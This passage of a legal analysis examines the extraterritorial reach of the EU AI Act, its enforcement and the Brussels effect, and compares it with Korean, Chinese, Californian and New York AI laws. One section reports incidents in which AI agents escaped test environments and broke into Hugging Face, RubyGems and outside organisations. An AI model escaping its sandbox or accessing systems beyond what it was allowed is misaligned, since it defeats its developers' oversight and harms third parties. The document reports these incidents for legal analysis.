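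The output clause covers a logo with no significant effect in Europe, but it can also be narrower than the effects doctrine, as one of Bartylla's examples shows. An AI system regulates temperatures in a server farm abroad that European users depend on. If the system fails, the damage in Europe could be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. But Bartylla would place the use of the output where the servers are, so the clause would not apply.

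A territorial explanation fits the text better, but it does not justify every application of the clause. In the recital's outsourcing case, the contractor delivers output to a European customer, much as the pulp producers sold to European buyers. Airlines likewise chose to fly to European airports. The designer made no comparable choice, and a stranger's use of its work is a weak reason to regulate the designer. If courts read the recital's intent requirement into the clause, they would exclude most such cases and bring the clause closer to Hand's rule in *Alcoa*, which required both an intended and an actual effect.

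### General-purpose models

The output clause applies only to AI systems. The Act covers the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider places the model on the EU market. This limit fits the way the Act divides responsibility, because a model normally has to become part of a system, such as a chatbot, before anyone can use its output. It also prevents an extreme result in which a developer anywhere might have to prepare documentation and a copyright policy for the EU because someone in Europe used a text that its model had helped to produce.

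In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that a company can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service, a public repository or a chatbot. The guidelines also cover a model used only in a company's internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the Union. The rights criterion comes close to an effects test, since it treats an effect on people's rights as placing the model on the market.

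The guidelines also address a developer that supplies a model to another company outside the Union that builds it into a system and sells that system in Europe. The developer generally counts as the model's provider, even though it sold nothing in Europe. Intel was in a similar position when its chips reached Europe in Lenovo's laptops. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that builds the system becomes the model's provider. A model developer can therefore avoid the Act by setting terms in advance. The British designer cannot do this under the literal output clause. Either way, someone remains responsible for the model under the guidelines, whereas Bartylla's proportionality limit might leave nobody responsible.

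### Enforcement since August 2026

A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the Union with a written mandate to carry out certain duties on the provider's behalf. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm. European officials can contact the representative within the Union, but the provider's staff, computers and most of its assets may remain abroad.

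The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, its body for supervising model providers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

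These powers concern models, so most are not relevant to the output clause. National authorities supervise most AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They and the AI Office can already act against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. A foreign dating app that used a prohibited form of biometric categorisation to match European users, another of Bartylla's examples, could therefore face enforcement now. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The recital's outsourcing example, the main case for which the EU wrote the clause, concerns a high-risk system, so the clause will not be tested in such a case for at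 least another year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission asked how providers secure their models, monitor them after release and allow outsiders to test them.

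### Agents that escaped from tests

The first serious dispute over the Act's scope concerns hacking by AI agents during tests. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in a report on Euronext. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

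Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats an anonymous Commission official's remarks to Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not cover testing and that treating an escape as putting an agent into service was "a bit of a stretch".

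The official's argument is close to a pure effects doctrine. American companies ran the tests, and the Act would apply because of what followed in Europe. International law might allow such a rule, since Hugging Face has customers in the EU and an attack on it could cause them foreseeable harm. But the AI Act would also have to contain the rule. In the airfreight cases, effects were enough because the competition articles do not specify any other link to the Union. Article 2 of the AI Act lists the links that count, and an impact on the market is not among them. The output clause is little help, because the victim of a break-in does not "use" the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

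The Commission has better arguments. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. This could make conduct during testing relevant once the provider markets the model in the EU. Article 2(8) also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, although that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape. Soares also reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

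None of these arguments clearly applies to a model that the company never releases in Europe. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that lawyers have not agreed on how it treats models still in testing. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written before the incidents, sets out four readings of Article 2(1)(a) to (c) under which the Act would cover models used only inside a company, and tests them against the counterarguments.

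According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The question about where incidents had affected the EU would matter most if the Commission based its jurisdiction on effects. In an open letter, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged the member states' leaders in the European Council to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. As of early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction under these powers, and no EU court appears to have interpreted the output clause.

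### Fines abroad and access to the market

A regulator can have prescriptive jurisdiction over a foreign company and still struggle to enforce its fines, as the GDPR cases against Clearview AI show. Clearview, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with the first decision, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four treated the database as monitoring people in the Union. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. European authorities cannot seize assets in the United States, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines.

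Restricting a model's availability avoids that difficulty, because the Commission can act within the EU and the provider loses sales there. This is a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have many European customers, even if a fine would be hard to collect. But restriction has limits as a response to incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another one.

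The power also gives authorities little leverage over companies that only the output clause covers, because these companies have not placed the system in question on the EU market and there may be nothing to withdraw. In an outsourcing case, European authorities can at least pressure the customer, for example by using data protection law to stop it from sending personal data to the contractor. A foreign company with no European customers, assets or staff would be in much the same position as Clearview.

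## 2012 to 2026: The Brussels effect and the reach of AI laws elsewhere

Companies sometimes follow EU rules in places where EU law does not bind them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a book in 2020. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, and de jure when legislatures elsewhere adopt similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already meets EU standards may lobby its own government to impose them on its domestic competitors.

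Suppose a company in Toronto runs a chatbot with users in France and Canada. The AI Act requires it to tell the users in France that they are dealing with a machine. The company finds a single design cheaper, so it shows the notice to everyone. The EU needs prescriptive jurisdiction to require the notice in France, and the effects doctrine is one possible basis for that jurisdiction. Showing the notice in Canada is a business decision that the company could reverse without breaking EU law.

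### The theory's five conditions

Bradford argued that the de facto effect depends on five conditions, which Almada (2025) summarises in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*:

- **Market size:** the EU market is valuable enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU has the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- **Stringent rules:** a company that meets the EU's standards will usually meet other countries' standards too.
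- **Inelastic targets:** whatever the EU regulates cannot easily escape. A bank can move a trade to another financial centre, but a shop cannot move its European customers.
- **Non-divisibility:** making one product for the whole world costs less than making a separate one for the EU.

Legal reach affects some of these conditions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) treats the size of the EU market as a reason for companies to build a compliant product, which they may then sell elsewhere. A law with a wider scope puts more of a company's sales at stake, which makes uniform compliance more likely. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) connects legal reach to inelasticity. If providers could avoid the AI Act by running their systems abroad, they would have little reason to comply with it, let alone apply it worldwide. The output clause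 prevents this by covering foreign providers when their systems' output is used in the EU.

The output clause probably adds little to the Brussels effect. The largest developers sell in the EU and fall under the Act anyway. The companies that only the output clause covers have few European sales to lose, so they have little commercial reason to change their products.

### Forecasts for the AI Act

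Siegmann and Anderljung, writing when the Act was still a proposal, describe a company that has already built a compliant product for Europe and must decide what to sell elsewhere. If it sells a different version, it may have to change a basic feature early in development, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of technology. If it sells the compliant version everywhere, it accepts higher costs or reduced functionality in countries that do not require compliance. In their account, the de facto effect occurs when keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

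They expected this for some high-risk systems, especially those of large American technology companies. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect was likely for medical devices, some worker-management tools and some legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. Developers of foundation models (now called general-purpose models) might also build in EU requirements so that their customers' products would comply by default. They also expected a de jure effect, with some copying of EU rules, more likely in China than in the United States.

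Their main forecast is still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original proposal, took effect before those duties.

Almada and Radu agreed that the Act would have a Brussels effect but expected it to be limited. They doubted that the Act was stringent enough, because it leaves most AI systems almost unregulated and some countries had proposed stricter rules for particular uses, such as recommender systems. Companies can also keep selling a system prohibited in the EU in countries where it remains legal. But Almada and Radu thought general-purpose models would be hard to divide into separate versions for different markets, since only a few companies can afford to train them and many others build on them.

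They also questioned whether the EU should want its rules to spread. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law. Product safety law works best for risks whose likelihood and severity a company can estimate, and it can miss small harms to people's rights that add up. Countries that copied the Act would also adopt this weakness, although most of them have the power to protect rights directly.

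A year later Almada identified two more obstacles. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply rules as complex as those on high-risk systems. Companies that find the rules too burdensome could also resist them, as could governments that prefer local solutions or another ally's approach. He predicted that more approaches to AI regulation would emerge in the following years.

### Who signed the code of practice

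In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, as signatories to the whole code, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. The list included no major Chinese developer.

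Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice on AI, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Google signed but, according to The Decoder, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

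These signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The Act binds a provider that markets its model in the EU whether or not it signs the code, which is one way to show compliance. Signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Better evidence would be a company that applied the code's measures to models or users outside the Act's scope because of the EU's rules.

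The safety chapter may have that result. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so testing it for dangerous capabilities before release benefits users everywhere. It is hard to show that the EU caused the testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Commission describes the chapter's contents as "state-of-the-art practices", and some of those practices came from the companies.

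Labelling raises the same problem. In July 2026 Meta said it would sign a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* explains that a company can consistently accept this code and reject the other because they support different parts of the Act. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

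Siegmann and Anderljung thought there was a modest chance that companies would extend such labels beyond Europe. But Meta dates its labeling policy to February 2024, before the Act entered into force (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Meta may have anticipated the law or had its own reasons to label content.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have also treated Europe separately. In 2023 Google left the EU out of the wide release of its chatbot Bard and launched it there about two months later, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal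 models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

None of these companies gave the AI Act as its main reason, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models did not yet apply. The cases are still relevant to non-divisibility. Training a second model is expensive, as Almada and Radu argued, but a company can keep a product out of Europe by training a single model and switching off access by country. Anything a developer builds into a model during training therefore tends to reach every country where the model is available, whereas a company can limit notices, labels and product features to Europe. Google and Apple both eventually launched after delays, which supports Bradford's argument about market size.

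Meta used its 2024 licence to keep the multimodal Llama 3.2 models off the EU market. The licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, except to use products that contained the models. An American company could therefore build an application on Llama and offer it to Europeans, and the AI Act could apply to that company's system.

### American opposition and the search for an agreement

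The US government has actively resisted in the way Almada described. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. When the Commission named the code's first signatories that August, his administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported.

In September 2026 the administration continued to rely on self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's code.

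This opposition cannot remove the duties of a company that sells in Europe, but it can make the EU more reluctant to add to them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report that Commission leaders had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, because it might be costly if other countries did not follow. The newspaper called the Act, once a blueprint, "a cautionary tale", and put the staff of the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. Bradford's theory assumes that the EU can set rules alone and let the market spread them. A Commission that waits for other countries is less confident that this will work, and a unit of about 40 people raises doubts about the EU's capacity to regulate.

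The EU has meanwhile sought an international agreement. It backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, it renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time.

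The United States wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security agreement, and EU countries worried about their freedom to regulate (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)).

The Brussels effect does not require the consent of the countries where it occurs, so a treaty, which governments consent to, would not be an example even if it resembled the AI Act. Almada and Radu make this distinction about the Council of Europe's convention on AI, in whose negotiations the Commission sought rules compatible with the Act.

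### What triggers AI laws elsewhere

Similar laws do not prove that one legislature copied another. Almada cites a 2024 Colorado statute that American lawyers described as influenced by the EU, and a Brazilian bill that takes its framework from the AI Act. He also notes that the Act's definition of an AI system drew on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A country whose definition matches the EU's may have used the same source. Rules on jurisdiction are useful evidence of whether a law was copied, because they often follow a country's older statutes.

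The table compares four laws: South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026; China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023; California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Link to the state | Size threshold | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Conduct abroad affects the Korean market or users | None in general; thresholds for appointing a representative | Corrective orders and modest fines |
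| China, interim measures | Service to the public in mainland China | None | Technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services |
| California, SB 53 | None stated | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Similar to California's | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

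Only the Korean law explicitly refers to effects. Article 4 applies it to acts abroad that affect the domestic market or users. A foreign company can therefore fall under the Act without an office or server in Korea, as the lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) explains in a column on domestic representatives. On its face, the clause is wider than the EU's output clause because it does not require anyone in Korea to use the system's output. It would cover Bartylla's server-farm example if the users were Korean. It also does not include *Alcoa*'s intent requirement or the word "substantial".

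The effects doctrine reached South Korea's AI Basic Act through the country's competition law, without any need for the EU's example. South Korea added a clause on foreign conduct that affects the domestic market to its competition statute in 2004, and later put "market or users" into its telecommunications and internet laws. The AI Basic Act takes its wording from these laws. In a 2014 case about airlines' fuel surcharges, the Supreme Court of Korea limited the competition clause to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. Korean courts could limit the AI Basic Act in the same way.

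The Act also requires some foreign companies without an address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative, much as the AI Act does. Lee traces this duty to Korean laws on telecommunications, the internet and personal data. A company must appoint one if it meets any of four criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
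- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year
- an earlier fine under a specified provision of the Act

If the representative breaks the law in performing its duties, the Act treats the violation as the company's own. The fine for failing to appoint one is a flat 20 million won, roughly €12,000, which is trivial for a company above the revenue threshold. The Act's broad prescriptive jurisdiction had produced little formal compliance by August 2026, when Anthropic was the only foreign company that had reported a representative and the government was urging others to follow (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, in ZDNet Korea).

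Korean companies that sell in Europe have to comply with the EU's Act as well. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026), also in ZDNet Korea, reported an industry view that the EU's Act would change little inside Korea but mattered for companies expanding abroad. The duty to comply when selling in Europe is part of the Act's ordinary legal reach. There would be a Brussels effect if those companies also followed the Act's rules in what they offered customers in Korea.

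China's measures have a territorial trigger, applying to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it. China can therefore enforce its rules inside its own territory, as the Commission can when it restricts a model's availability. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to imitate the EU more readily than the United States would, but China's measures took effect a year before the AI Act.

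SB 53 covers developers based on their revenue and the computing power they use for training, and it mentions no link to California. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but these thresholds determine which risks a developer must manage, not which developers the law covers. For companies headquartered in California, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ordinary territorial jurisdiction is enough. A foreign developer could invoke the California courts' presumption against applying state law elsewhere, which resembles the one Holmes used in 1909. New York's law avoids some of that uncertainty by stating a territorial link, which a company can meet by deploying a model in the state.

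The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the EU's rules do in part. Their computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, seems to come from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the same figure. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The clearest copying was by New York from California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's framework, and said she wanted a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states.
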